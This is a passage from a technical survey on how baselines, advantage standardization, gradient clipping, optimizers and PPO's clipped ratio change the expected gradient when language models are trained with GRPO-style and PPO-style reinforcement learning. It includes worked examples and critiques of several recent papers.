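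*SeeUPO* (2026) draws this distinction and finds a remaining bias only when the objective discounts later rewards. If the discount is 0.9 per turn, a reward ten turns later should count for about 35% of its value, but it is included in the total at full value. Leaving the attempt out of the group mean does not correct this bias, because the error is in the return, not the baseline.

Another option is to compute a separate mean for each turn. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to write and revise kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. At each turn, it sums each attempt's rewards from then on and subtracts the group's mean sum. Some attempts end early or become invalid, so N_t, the number of attempts at turn t, tends to fall in later turns. Subtracting the mean multiplies the expected gradient for turn t by 1 − 1/N_t. With 16 attempts in the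 first turn and two in the third, the factors are 15/16 and 1/2, so the algorithm gives later turns too little weight relative to earlier ones.

The proposed fix, TRLOO, applies the leave-one-out baseline at each turn. In training runs with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 16 attempts per problem and up to three turns, TRLOO outperformed the group mean at every turn, producing more kernels that were correct and at least as fast as a reference implementation. The group-mean run stopped improving after about 200 steps. When all 16 attempts remain, the updates from the two baselines differ in scale by less than 7%, so this difference could matter much only where few attempts were left.

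Liu, Xu and colleagues also argue that TRLOO strengthens the signal from rare successes, because a success no longer raises the baseline subtracted from it. The signal does grow in absolute terms, but penalties for failures in the same group grow in proportion, so the relative weights of successes and failures stay the same. TRLOO also does not correct every effect of missing attempts. If a program discards an attempt because of its response at the current turn, for instance because the response was too long, the remaining responses are no longer an unbiased sample from the policy. Their mean score may then differ from zero, so even a baseline that ignores their rewards can affect the update.

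In a version of GRPO that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyze in *SocialRL*, a study of training models for conversations with social goals, all turns share one mean. The algorithm averages the rewards of all M turns in all G dialogues, and subtracts this average from each reward before adding up the rewards that follow a turn. Without discounting, and before any division by the standard deviation, their derivation implies that the expected gradient for turn m is multiplied by

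1 − (M − m + 1)/(G · M)

At the first turn, the algorithm subtracts the shared mean M times, once for each remaining reward, so the dialogue's own rewards have a large weight in the total subtracted. At the last turn, it subtracts the mean only once. With ten turns and eight dialogues, the first turn keeps 87.5% of its gradient and the last turn keeps 98.75%. Because these fractions differ, the update changes direction, and adjusting the learning rate cannot correct this. Leaving the dialogue's own rewards out of the mean would.

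Wang and colleagues note that the discrepancy falls in proportion to 1/G, and they consider noise the greater problem. The group-based baseline is the same for two dialogues after the same number of turns, even if one is close to agreement and the other has broken down. They therefore chose PPO with a value function.

### Discarding groups with equal rewards

When all responses in a group receive the same reward, every group-mean or leave-one-out advantage is zero. Such groups are common when a prompt is much too hard or too easy. They use computation without contributing to the update, so many programs discard them. The effect of discarding them depends on what the program does next.

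If the program filters out uniform groups but still divides the summed gradient by the original number of groups, the update does not change. If it divides by the number of remaining groups, the step becomes longer, but every prompt's gradient is scaled by the same factor. The program can also draw new prompts until the batch is full. *What Broke & Why* recommends this dynamic sampling, a feature of the GRPO variant DAPO, when the share of uniform groups keeps rising. Hard prompts then appear less often in the final batch, because their groups are more often uniform, but their remaining groups have a larger average gradient. These two effects cancel exactly, so the expected update has the same direction as it would without the filter.

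If the program keeps a prompt and redraws its responses until the group contains different rewards, it divides that prompt's expected gradient by the probability of drawing such a group. With eight responses per group, each scored right or wrong, this multiplies the gradient by about 13 for a prompt the model solves 1% of the time and by 1.01 for one it solves half the time. Redrawing therefore gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight relative to those in between.

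Filtering also matters if the baseline does not come from the group. With a fixed baseline b, responses in a uniform group usually have nonzero advantages, so discarding the group removes part of the gradient. In the two-answer example with p = 0.2 and groups of two, the expected update from mixed groups, counting discarded groups as zero, is

0.128 − 0.096 · b

instead of 0.16. Without the filter, b would have no effect. With it, a baseline equal to the mean reward of 0.2 gives about 0.109, and a baseline above 4/3 moves the policy towards the wrong answer. The mean weighted score is no longer zero, because the filter removes whole groups according to the answers they contain.

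### What "Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased" proves

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that the group mean treats hard and easy prompts differently. They take rewards of 0 or 1, write p for the probability of a right answer, and compare the group-mean advantage with r − p, the advantage under the policy's exact expected reward. Their theorem covers only mixed groups, those with at least one right and one wrong answer. In such groups the average error is

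p(1 − p) · [p^(G−1) − (1 − p)^(G−1)] / [1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G]

This bias in the advantages comes from selection, and it is negative when p is below one half and positive when p is above it. For a hard prompt, most discarded groups contain only wrong answers, so the remaining groups have a higher proportion of right answers than the policy produces overall. Their mean reward overestimates p, which makes the advantages too low. If p is below 1/G, the mean of every mixed group overestimates p, since even one right answer makes the mean at least 1/G.

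Yang and colleagues also condition on whether the answer was right. They find that right answers to hard prompts get too little credit and wrong answers to easy prompts get too small a penalty. The following values are calculated from their formulas for a prompt with p = 0.1 and groups of eight.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all responses | 10% | 90% |
| Share of responses in mixed groups | 17.6% | 82.4% |
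| Advantage under the exact expected reward | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Average group-mean advantage in mixed groups | 0.79 | −0.17 |
| Average leave-one-out advantage in mixed groups | 0.90 | −0.19 |

A right answer receives 0.79 instead of 0.9, a shortfall of one eighth. Here the shortfall comes entirely from the factor (G − 1)/G, and the leave-one-out baseline removes it. Wrong answers receive a larger penalty than under the exact expected reward, which also makes the right answer more probable.

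The expected update depends on the average of the advantage times the score, not on the average error of the advantage. In the two-answer policy, the true gradient at p = 0.1 is 0.09. Mixed groups produce a higher average, 0.138, because they contain more right answers than usual. They make up 57% of all groups, and the others contribute zero, so the overall average is 0.079, or 7/8 of the true gradient. The result is the same for an easy prompt with p = 0.9. The group mean therefore does not make training favour easy prompts over hard ones, as long as the algorithm does not also divide by the standard deviation.

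The paper explicitly states that the average error is zero over all groups, and that its results do not show that the group mean is biased without the selection. Its title and some of its conclusions go further, including the suggestion that the bias makes policies learn too little from hard prompts.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues give more weight to prompts that are hard relative to the model's recent success rate, and less to easy ones. They report that adding these weights to GRPO and two of its variants consistently improves results on five mathematics benchmarks, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Since mean-centring scales the expected gradient by the same factor for every prompt, the weights change which prompts training prioritizes rather than correcting a bias in the expected gradient. The results may still be good evidence for emphasizing hard prompts.

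### When the value function also predicts the future

Computing the advantages before refitting the value function keeps each sample's own reward out of its baseline. It does not prevent a separate bias in GAE, which arises because the value function can serve as more than a baseline. GAE starts from one-step errors in the predictions,

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

and adds them up with decreasing weights:

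A_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

Here γ is the discount for later rewards, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on predictions. Collecting the terms gives

A_t = Σ_{k≥0} (γλ)^k · r_{t+k} + Σ_{k≥1} (1 − λ)λ^(k−1)γ^k · V(s_{t+k}) − V(s_t)

The last term, V(s_t), is an ordinary baseline, so its errors average out. The predictions in the middle sum stand in for rewards that the algorithm has given less weight. This substitution is called bootstrapping. The current action influences which states come next, so errors in these predictions can favour one action over another. If V differs from the true expected return by ε(s), the expected gradient at time t is off by

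Σ_{k≥1} (1 − λ)λ^(k−1)γ^k · E[ε(s_{t+k}) · g_t]

At λ = 1, this bias is zero for any value function, because the predictions for later states cancel. When λ is below 1, Schulman and colleagues guarantee an unbiased result only if the value function is exact.

A two-step version of the two-answer example shows the effect. The policy first chooses between left, with probability p = 0.2, and right, and receives no reward yet. In the second step it has no choice to make and receives 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. Without discounting, the advantage of the first action is

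λ · (final reward) + (1 − λ) · V(next state) − V(first state)

and the expected gradient is 0.16 · [λ + (1 − λ)(V(left) − V(right))]. The true gradient is 0.16.

| Predicted return after left and after right | λ = 1 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (exact) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 (both too high) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.16 | 0.152 | 0.08 | 0 |
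| 0 and 1 (reversed) | 0.16 | 0.144 | 0 | −0.16 |

The result does not depend on the prediction for the first state. An equal error in the predictions for both later states does not change it either, since it acts like a constant added to the reward. Only the error in the difference between those two predictions matters. If the value function ranks the two states in the wrong order, a λ below one half moves the policy away from the reward.

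At λ = 0.95 the bias in this example is at most 10%, but it grows with the delay between action and reward. Without discounting, a reward that arrives k steps after the action has a direct weight of λ^k. This weight is 60% after 10 steps but only 0.6% after 100, when nearly all of the signal has to come through the predictions for the states in between. The definition of a step therefore matters when training language models. *SocialRL* uses λ = 0.95 and treats a whole utterance as a step. Its dialogues last 10 to 20 turns, so the final reward still has a substantial direct effect on the first turn. If each token were a step, the signal for the early tokens of a long response would depend almost entirely on the value function at the same λ.

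Schulman and colleagues note that a γ below 1 biases the gradient of the undiscounted return even with a perfect value function, while a λ below 1 biases it only when the value function is wrong. In their experiments the best λ was much lower than the best γ, which they attribute to λ introducing less bias when the value function is reasonably accurate.

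## Dividing advantages and gradients by their own spread

Standardizing the advantages divides them by their standard deviation, which keeps them roughly the same size throughout training, whatever the scale of the rewards. But this standard deviation is computed from the data, so a baseline that changes it also changes the size of the expected update. If each prompt has its own divisor, the direction changes as well.

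### One divisor for the whole minibatch

A typical PPO program computes the advantages for a whole batch, splits the batch into minibatches, and standardizes within each minibatch by replacing every advantage A with

(A − μ)/(σ + ε)

where μ and σ are the minibatch's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this per-minibatch standardization as a common implementation detail of PPO.

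A constant baseline has no effect under this procedure. Subtracting the same number from every reward lowers every advantage and their mean by that number and leaves their spread unchanged. The standardized advantages are therefore the same with or without the baseline in every minibatch, not just on average.

A baseline that differs between states does not cancel. For one-step tasks, the variance of the advantages has two parts:

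σ² = (average variance of the reward within a state) + (variance across states of the expected reward minus the baseline)

The baseline affects only the second part, which is zero when the baseline equals the expected reward in every state. Among state-dependent baselines, an exact value function therefore gives the smallest spread and the largest standardized update.

Suppose half of a large batch consists of responses to an easy prompt, which the policy answers correctly 90% of the time, and the other half consists of responses to a hard prompt, which it answers correctly 10% of the time. Dividing by σ multiplies the reward gradient by 1/σ.

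| Baseline for the easy and the hard prompt | Standard deviation of the advantages | Factor on the reward gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (or any other constant) | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 (exact) | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 (reversed) | 0.85 | 1.2 |

Replacing a constant baseline with the exact success rates enlarges the update by two thirds. A lower learning rate would compensate if the update contained only the reward gradient. But many training objectives add an entropy bonus, which encourages varied choices, or a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference policy. These terms have fixed coefficients, and the program usually does not divide them by σ. The better baseline therefore gives the reward two thirds more weight relative to them. This balance can shift during training as a value function improves, even if no setting changes.

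*ResT* (2025) shows that dividing by the exact standard deviation σ of the policy's rewards gives an expected update equal to the true gradient divided by σ, so the gradient's direction does not change. Estimating the mean and standard deviation from G samples adds an error of order 1/G. *SeeUPO* argues that batch-wise statistics are constants within one update and so do not change which policy is optimal for that update. This argument does not cover an entropy or KL term outside the division. The statistics are also noisy in small minibatches, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as one reason PPO often trains more stably with large batches.

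### Step sizes that follow the spread

Tucker and colleagues describe dividing by the batch's spread as an adaptive learning rate that limits the variance of the gradient. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) likewise treats it as a step size that changes during training. On simulated-robot tasks, the standard deviation of the raw advantages either fell quickly and then levelled off, or rose gradually. Dividing by it therefore lengthens later steps where it fell and shortens them where it rose. Standardization improved PPO's performance on some tasks and reduced it on others.

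*How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found that dividing advantages by their spread harmed the training of simulated agents that have to reach a given point. It tested two explanations. One was that advantages early in training can be so small that dividing by their spread produces sudden large gradients. The other was that advantages later become larger and more variable, so each minibatch gives a poor estimate of their mean and spread. With one of the two network types and limited computation, agents trained with a modified normalization scheme scored 40.1 on a measure of success and path efficiency, compared with 32.8 without normalization. With limited samples, the scores were about equal, at 61.8 and 63.2. Training still became unstable later, so neither explanation was sufficient.

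Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, argue that advantages, and therefore updates, should shrink towards zero as a policy approaches the best it can do, but standardization prevents this. For example, if every response in a batch is right and the value function's predictions miss the reward by about 0.01, the raw advantages are also about 0.01 and consist only of prediction errors. Standardization scales them up to about 1. If the value function serves only as a baseline, these errors still average out, but each update contains a hundred times as much noise.

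Qi and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Removing standardization left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition they had excluded from the training data. With standardization, the largest advantages grew during training. They used a variant of PPO with a different clipping rule, so the result may not apply exactly to standard PPO.

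Qi and colleagues also object that subtracting the batch mean can make a small positive advantage negative. With fresh data, a large batch and no clipping, the sign change is harmless on average, because the batch mean is then almost a constant baseline. It can matter with PPO's clipping, which depends on the sign of the advantage.

### A separate divisor for each prompt

GRPO also subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, but within each prompt's group of G responses. A baseline that depends only on the prompt is constant within the group, so subtracting the group mean removes it, even if it would change the update under PPO's standardization.

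The divisor, however, now differs between prompts. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a large group, the mean reward approaches the success rate p, and the standard deviation approaches √(p(1 − p)). The expected update for the prompt is then

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

In the two-answer example, ∇p is p(1 − p), so the division turns the gradient into its square root. Without division, the gradient is 0.25 for a prompt with p = 0.5 and 0.0196 for a prompt with p = 0.02, a ratio of about 12.8. With division, the gradients are 0.5 and 0.14, a ratio of about 3.6.

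The division also changes what the algorithm maximizes. The expected update becomes the gradient of 2·arcsin √p rather than of p, because the derivative of 2·arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, credit this result to Thrampoulidis and others. The baseline does not cause this change, because subtracting the group mean alone scales every prompt's gradient by the same factor. Dividing by √(p(1 − p)) would give the arcsine objective with any fixed baseline.

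For a single prompt, both objectives increase with p, so they rank policies the same way. Their rankings can differ when raising the success rate on one prompt lowers it on another. Suppose a parameter change raises the success rate on one prompt from 2% to 5% and lowers it on another from 50% to 42%. The average success rate falls from 26% to 23.5%, but the average of 2·arcsin √p rises.

Dr. GRPO, which Zichen Liu and others proposed in 2025, does not divide by the standard deviation and so returns to maximizing the average success rate. According to Bay and Yearick, Liu's group had observed that this division gives very easy and very hard questions more weight than medium ones. Dr. GRPO also removes normalization by response length, so comparing the full GRPO and Dr. GRPO algorithms does not isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

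### Groups of ordinary size

Training runs often use groups of 8 or 16 responses, which are far from the large-group limit. Bay and Yearick derive the exact update for a group in which k of the G answers are right. The standardized advantage is √((G − k)/k) for each right answer and −√(k/(G − k)) for each wrong one. Averaging the advantage times the score over the group gives

(√(k(G − k))/G) · (mean score of right answers − mean score of wrong answers)

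The factor in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without the division, it would be the variance, k(G − k)/G². In a group of eight, a single right answer therefore gives a factor 66% as large as an even split does, compared with 44% without the division.

Averaging this formula over all possible groups gives the expected update. The table shows its size in the two-answer example, relative to a prompt with p = 0.5.

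| Success rate p | No division | Division, groups of eight | Division, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 45% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 25% | 44% |
| 0.02 | 8% | 11% | 28% |

With groups of eight, the ratio between the weights at p = 0.5 and p = 0.02 is about 9.2, much closer to the 12.8 without division than to the large-group value of 3.6. Very hard prompts usually produce either no right answer, and therefore no update, or exactly one, so the divisor is nearly the same whenever there is an update, whatever the value of p. In groups of eight, division raises a prompt's weight relative to one with p = 0.5 by at most about 43%.

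To estimate the effect on real data, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with success rates measured from 64 attempts by Llama-3.1-8B. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% contribute 13.9% of the gradient without division and 24.7% with it. The share from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. In a simulated training run with groups of eight, the extreme problems contributed 14.3% without division and 17.0% with it.

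The simulation had 6,000 prompts with initial success rates drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts with the lowest initial success rates reached an average of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. Some of this difference may come from step size, since the standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most 0.5 and dividing by it at least doubles every update. Each prompt also had its own parameter, so progress on one could not harm another. The choice of objective matters most when prompts share parameters, as they all do in a language model.

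### What the REINFORCE++ proof establishes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, object to GRPO's divisor for a different reason. They claim to prove that GRPO's advantage is biased and recommend dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation instead.

Their proof assumes that each reward is the prompt's expected reward plus independent Gaussian noise e. The standardized advantage subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation D. For a given value of e, its average is

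(1 − 1/G) · e · E[1/D | e]

They show that this does not equal e for every e, and call the advantage biased.

But no standardized advantage would meet this criterion in general. Dividing by the exact standard deviation σ gives e/σ, which differs from e unless σ is 1, and batch-wise standardization has the same property. The informative part of the proof is that E[1/D | e] varies with e. An unusually high or low reward widens the spread of its own group, which shrinks its advantage. Small groups therefore compress extreme rewards. With two responses, the advantages are 1 and −1 whenever the rewards differ, regardless of the size of the difference.

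The proof does not show how this affects the expected gradient. Write h(r) for the average standardized advantage of a response with reward r. The other responses are independent of this one, so

E[A · g] = E[h(r) · g]

If the rewards are 0 and 1, this equals [h(1) − h(0)] · ∇p. The difference in brackets is positive whenever the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. For any single prompt, GRPO's expected update therefore points exactly along the true gradient at every group size, even though the advantage is biased under Hu and colleagues' definition. Errors in direction arise only when the algorithm adds up updates from prompts whose bracketed factors differ. Rewards of 0 and 1 are standard for automatically checked answers, but the Gaussian assumption excludes them.

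With more than two possible rewards, the expected update can point in the wrong direction even for one prompt. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between a safe action, which always earns 1, and a risky one, which earns 10 with probability 0.15 and otherwise nothing. The risky action is better on average because its expected reward is 1.5. But in a group of two with one safe and one risky action, the safe action earns more 85% of the time. Standardization removes the size of the difference, so the expected update favours the safe action. Subtracting the group mean without dividing favours the risky one. Larger groups reduce the problem because the divisor varies less from group to group.

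REINFORCE++ has two main versions. One samples a single response per prompt and standardizes rewards across the batch, which amounts to a constant baseline. It includes the KL penalty in the reward, so the division scales both. The other subtracts each group's mean and then divides by the batch's standard deviation. Its KL penalty is a separate term that isn't divided. In the earlier example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, replacing a constant baseline with group means would therefore give the reward about two thirds more weight relative to that separate penalty if the groups were large.

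### Group-wise and batch-wise division compared

Hu and colleagues report the following scores for GRPO and versions of REINFORCE++. The tool-use score is an average over five sets of competition mathematics problems that a model could use Python programs to solve.

| Test | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-Arena-Hard (general instructions) | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles), average | 55.7 | 62.1 |
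| AIME 2024, eight attempts | 18.96 | 21.04 |
| AMC 2023, eight attempts | 59.22 | 60.47 |
| MATH-500 | 73.0 | 72.0 |
| Tool use, average | 22.58 | 24.10 |

A test of overfitting used only 30 questions from the 2024 AIME for training. GRPO reached 95.0% on these questions but 0.0% on the 2025 competition, while REINFORCE++ reached 71.0% and 2.5%. When a question counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the 2025 scores were 0.4 for GRPO and 40.0 for REINFORCE++.

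These results favour REINFORCE++ in most cases, but in several comparisons the methods differed in more than the divisor, so those tests cannot show how much of the gain came from it. On Chat-Arena-Hard, GRPO used four responses per prompt and REINFORCE++ used one, so the baselines differed too. In the tool-use test, REINFORCE++ also used a different estimator for the KL penalty.

Hu and colleagues also cite three later studies that support batch-wise division. They report that the largest, ScaleRL, compared the two divisors in experiments totalling 16,000 GPU-hours and found batch-wise division slightly better in both efficiency and final performance. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on a reasoning model, compared division within minibatches, division within groups and no normalization, and found no significant difference in test performance or in how response lengths grew. Mistral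 AI chose minibatch statistics to avoid giving easy or hard questions extra weight.

The calculation for groups of eight makes a small effect plausible. The size of the effect also depends on the training data. If most prompts have similar success rates, the group divisors are similar too, so dividing by group or by batch gives nearly the same relative weights. The difference grows as prompts vary more in difficulty and as groups get larger.

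### The case for standardization, and its cost in noise

Standardizing advantages makes training insensitive to reward scale. Multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the standardized advantages unchanged, so developers can reuse a learning rate on a task with a different reward scale. Without standardization, updates can become too large when advantages are very large, or negligible when they are very small.

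Dividing within each prompt also has a statistical justification, because the arcsine is a classical variance-stabilizing transform. If someone estimates a success rate p from G attempts and computes 2·arcsin √p from that estimate, the result has a variance of about 1/G for nearly every p. GRPO therefore maximizes a quantity that can be estimated about equally precisely for hard, medium and easy prompts.

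Dividing by the spread also helps hard prompts catch up sooner. In the two-answer example with large groups and small steps, raising a success rate from 2% to 50% without division takes 8.7 times as long as raising one from 20% to 50%. Division reduces that ratio to 4.6. But it gives the same extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always answers correctly, since p = 0.98 gives the same divisor as p = 0.02. Developers who want to emphasize only the hard prompts can use explicit weights, as Yang and colleagues do.

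In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance. The gradient from the rewards grew steadily with this variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms was about the same in every group. The KL and entropy terms therefore dominated the update on prompts with low variance. They argue that this pushes models towards reasoning templates that hardly depend on the question.

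Dividing by the spread strengthens the reward gradient on these prompts, but it also amplifies noise. If an environment can reward the same response differently on different occasions, part of the reward variance is due to chance. Wang and colleagues prove that the variance of the standardized gradient estimate has a lower bound proportional to the share of the reward variance that comes from chance. This share is close to one when a prompt's responses hardly differ in quality. If a checker always gives the same response the same reward, the share is zero, and so is the bound.

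They recommend giving low-variance prompts no weight, whereas GRPO's divisor gives them more. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, filtering out these prompts raised a 3-billion-parameter model's best success rate from 17% to 38%.

### Rewards that depend on the other responses

So far, each response's reward has depended only on that response. Some training methods instead reward a response for differing from the others in its group, to keep a model's answers varied. Even subtracting the mean then changes the objective, because a response affects the other rewards in its own baseline. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true gradient counts a response's effect on the others' rewards with weight +1, while a group-mean baseline counts it with weight −1/(G − 1), where G is the group size. In groups of two, a bonus for differing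 from the other response raises both rewards equally, so it disappears from the advantages.

Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second distortion, which can change the final policy even for a single prompt. Gao and colleagues studied a choice among four answers of quality 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, with a bonus for disagreeing with the rest of the group. For each method, they calculated the fixed point, the policy at which the expected update is zero. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on the same task with standardization. The table shows the probability of the best answer.

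| Group size | Fixed point, mean subtraction only | Fixed point, with division | Trained model, with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | – |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.814 | – |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

The shift is large for groups of four, almost absent for groups of six, and moderate for groups of eight. By their formula, the policy that maximizes the reward chooses the best answer with probability 0.54. Division happens to bring the policy closer to this value for groups of four and eight, but it does not do so reliably. When they trained a model to reproduce the distribution of human survey answers, division slightly increased the error for groups of four, from 0.181 to 0.207. Gao and colleagues instead credit each response with its effect on the whole group's reward, which restores the true gradient, and they do not divide by the standard deviation.

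### Clipping the gradient and using Adam

Many training programs also rescale the gradient after combining advantages and scores. With gradient-norm clipping, if the gradient estimate is longer than a limit, the program shortens it to that limit. This prevents rare, very large steps, but it also lets the baseline change the expected update.

In the two-answer example with p = 0.8, the true gradient is 0.16. Before being clipped at 0.3, each estimate is 0.2(1 − b) after a right answer and 0.8b after a wrong one.

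| Baseline b | Estimate after a right answer | Estimate after a wrong answer | Expected update, one sample per step | Expected update, four samples per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 (the mean reward) | 0.04 | 0.64, clipped to 0.3 | 0.092 | 0.148 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 1.6, clipped to 0.3 | −0.10 | 0.075 |

With b = 2, rare large corrections offset frequent small steps in the wrong direction. Clipping shortens the corrections but not the wrong steps, so the expected update reverses. Even with the mean reward, a standard baseline, clipping removes more than 40% of the expected update. Averaging four samples before clipping prevents most of this loss and makes the expected update for b = 2 positive again, because averages are less extreme than single estimates. In large batches, a baseline affects the clipped update mainly when the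 gradient's length is often near or above the limit.

Adam, a widely used optimizer, rescales each parameter's step separately. It keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and moves the parameter by roughly the learning rate times m/√v. If the gradients have a steady mean and variance and both running averages cover many steps, the average step is approximately

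learning rate · mean / √(mean² + variance)

A lower variance therefore makes the average step longer. In the introduction's example with p = 0.2, the average gradient was 0.16 for every baseline. With one sample per step, the average Adam step would be 1.0 times the learning rate for b = 0.8, 0.55 for the mean reward, 0.45 for no baseline, and 0.22 for b = −1. With 100 samples per step, it would be 0.91 times the learning rate even for b = −1. In a model with many parameters, the ones with noisier gradients move less relative to their average gradient, so a baseline can also change the direction of the expected step.

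Adam cancels any constant factor on the whole gradient, because the factor multiplies m and √v equally. It therefore largely removes the effect on step length of (G − 1)/G and of a batch-wise divisor that stays constant over time. It does not undo the changed balance between the reward and a separate entropy or KL term, or GRPO's different weights for different prompts, because these change the gradient before Adam rescales it.

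Noise affects the size of Adam's steps more than where training settles. At a fixed point the average gradient is zero, so Adam's average step is approximately zero however noisy the gradients are. Gao and colleagues simulated Adam on choices among four answers for 3,000 steps, with 256 responses per step. When they used each batch for a single update, the average policy late in training differed from the fixed points calculated without Adam by at most 0.008, summed over the answers' probabilities.

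## PPO's clipped ratio and the experiments with random rewards

PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of data. After the first step, the policy in training differs from the one that generated the batch. PPO corrects for the difference with the importance ratio, but its clipping removes the gradient from some samples whose ratio has moved too far from 1. Which samples are affected depends on the sign of their advantage, which depends partly on the baseline, so even a constant baseline fixed in advance can change the expected update.

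### When PPO drops a sample

PPO uses the importance ratio ρ between the current policy and the old policy that generated the batch. Without clipping, PPO maximizes the average of ρA over the batch, where A is the advantage. The gradient of ρ is ρ times the score, so the gradient of this objective is the ratio-weighted estimate from the introduction, and a fixed baseline does not change its expected value.

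Repeated steps on this objective can change the policy too much. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore replaced ρA with

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε. A common value of ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. When the minimum is the term with a clipped ratio, it no longer depends on the policy, so the sample's gradient is zero.

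| | Ratio below 1 − ε | Ratio within the range | Ratio above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | kept | kept | dropped |
| Negative advantage | dropped | kept | kept |

A positive advantage pushes an action's probability up. Once the probability has risen by more than 20%, PPO drops the sample's gradient. If the probability has fallen instead, PPO keeps the gradient so that later steps can reverse the fall. For a negative advantage, PPO drops the gradient once the probability has fallen by more than 20% and keeps it if the probability has risen. The ratio of new to old probability can still leave the clipping range, because one large step can overshoot it and other samples' gradients can push the ratio further.

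Clipping improved performance in experiments by Schulman and colleagues. They compared objectives on seven simulated-robot tasks, with three runs per task, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. The average score was −0.39 for the unclipped objective and 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2.

If the sampling and training software compute identical probabilities, every ratio is 1 on the first gradient step after sampling, so PPO's gradient equals the unclipped one. Clipping can affect only the second and later steps on the same batch.

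### One batch, three baselines

Suppose that in the two-answer example the old policy was right with probability 0.8, and that earlier steps on the same batch have raised this to 0.87. The ratio is 0.87/0.8 = 1.09 for the right answer and 0.13/0.2 = 0.65 for the wrong one. With ε = 0.2, the right answer's ratio is within the range of 0.8 to 1.2, and the wrong answer's is below it. PPO therefore drops wrong answers from the gradient if their advantage is negative, as it is with every positive baseline.

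| Baseline b | Advantage of right and wrong answers | Expected gradient without clipping | Expected gradient with clipping | Where many small steps on this batch end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 (the old mean reward) | 0.2 and −0.8 | 0.113 | 0.023 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 and −1.5 | 0.113 | −0.057 | 0.84 |

Without clipping, right answers contribute 0.113 · (1 − b) to the expected update and wrong answers contribute 0.113 · b, so b cancels in the sum. With clipping and a positive b, only the right answers contribute. In the introduction's identity, this makes the mean weighted score 0.113 instead of zero, so each unit added to b lowers the expected update by 0.113.

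The last column assumes a batch large enough for the answers to appear in their expected proportions. With b = 0.8, the success rate rises more slowly after it passes 0.84, where PPO starts dropping wrong answers, and stops rising at 0.96, where PPO starts dropping right answers too. With b = 1.5, only right answers still contribute to the gradient once the success rate passes 0.84, and their negative advantages push it back down. The baseline can therefore affect both where training on a batch ends and how fast it gets there.

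Clipping is meant to slow updates somewhat, so a smaller gradient at b = 0.8 is not a fault in itself. But the amount of slowing depends on the baseline, which was supposed to affect only noise. A baseline near the mean reward avoids the reversal in the last row, although it does not restore the unclipped gradient.

### A random reward is a random baseline

Suppose a program ignores the answers and sets each reward R by tossing a coin. Training on R is the same as training on a reward of zero with a baseline of −R. This baseline is random but independent of the action, so the proof in the introduction applies and the expected gradient is zero. If the policy still moves in a consistent direction over many runs, the cause must be either a violated condition of the proof or an effect that accumulates over many steps.

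With GRPO the test is more specific. GRPO computes its advantages from the rewards alone, so advantages based on coin tosses are independent of the responses, and they average zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes neither property. For any weighted score h that does not depend on the advantage,

E[A · h] = E[A] · E[h] = 0

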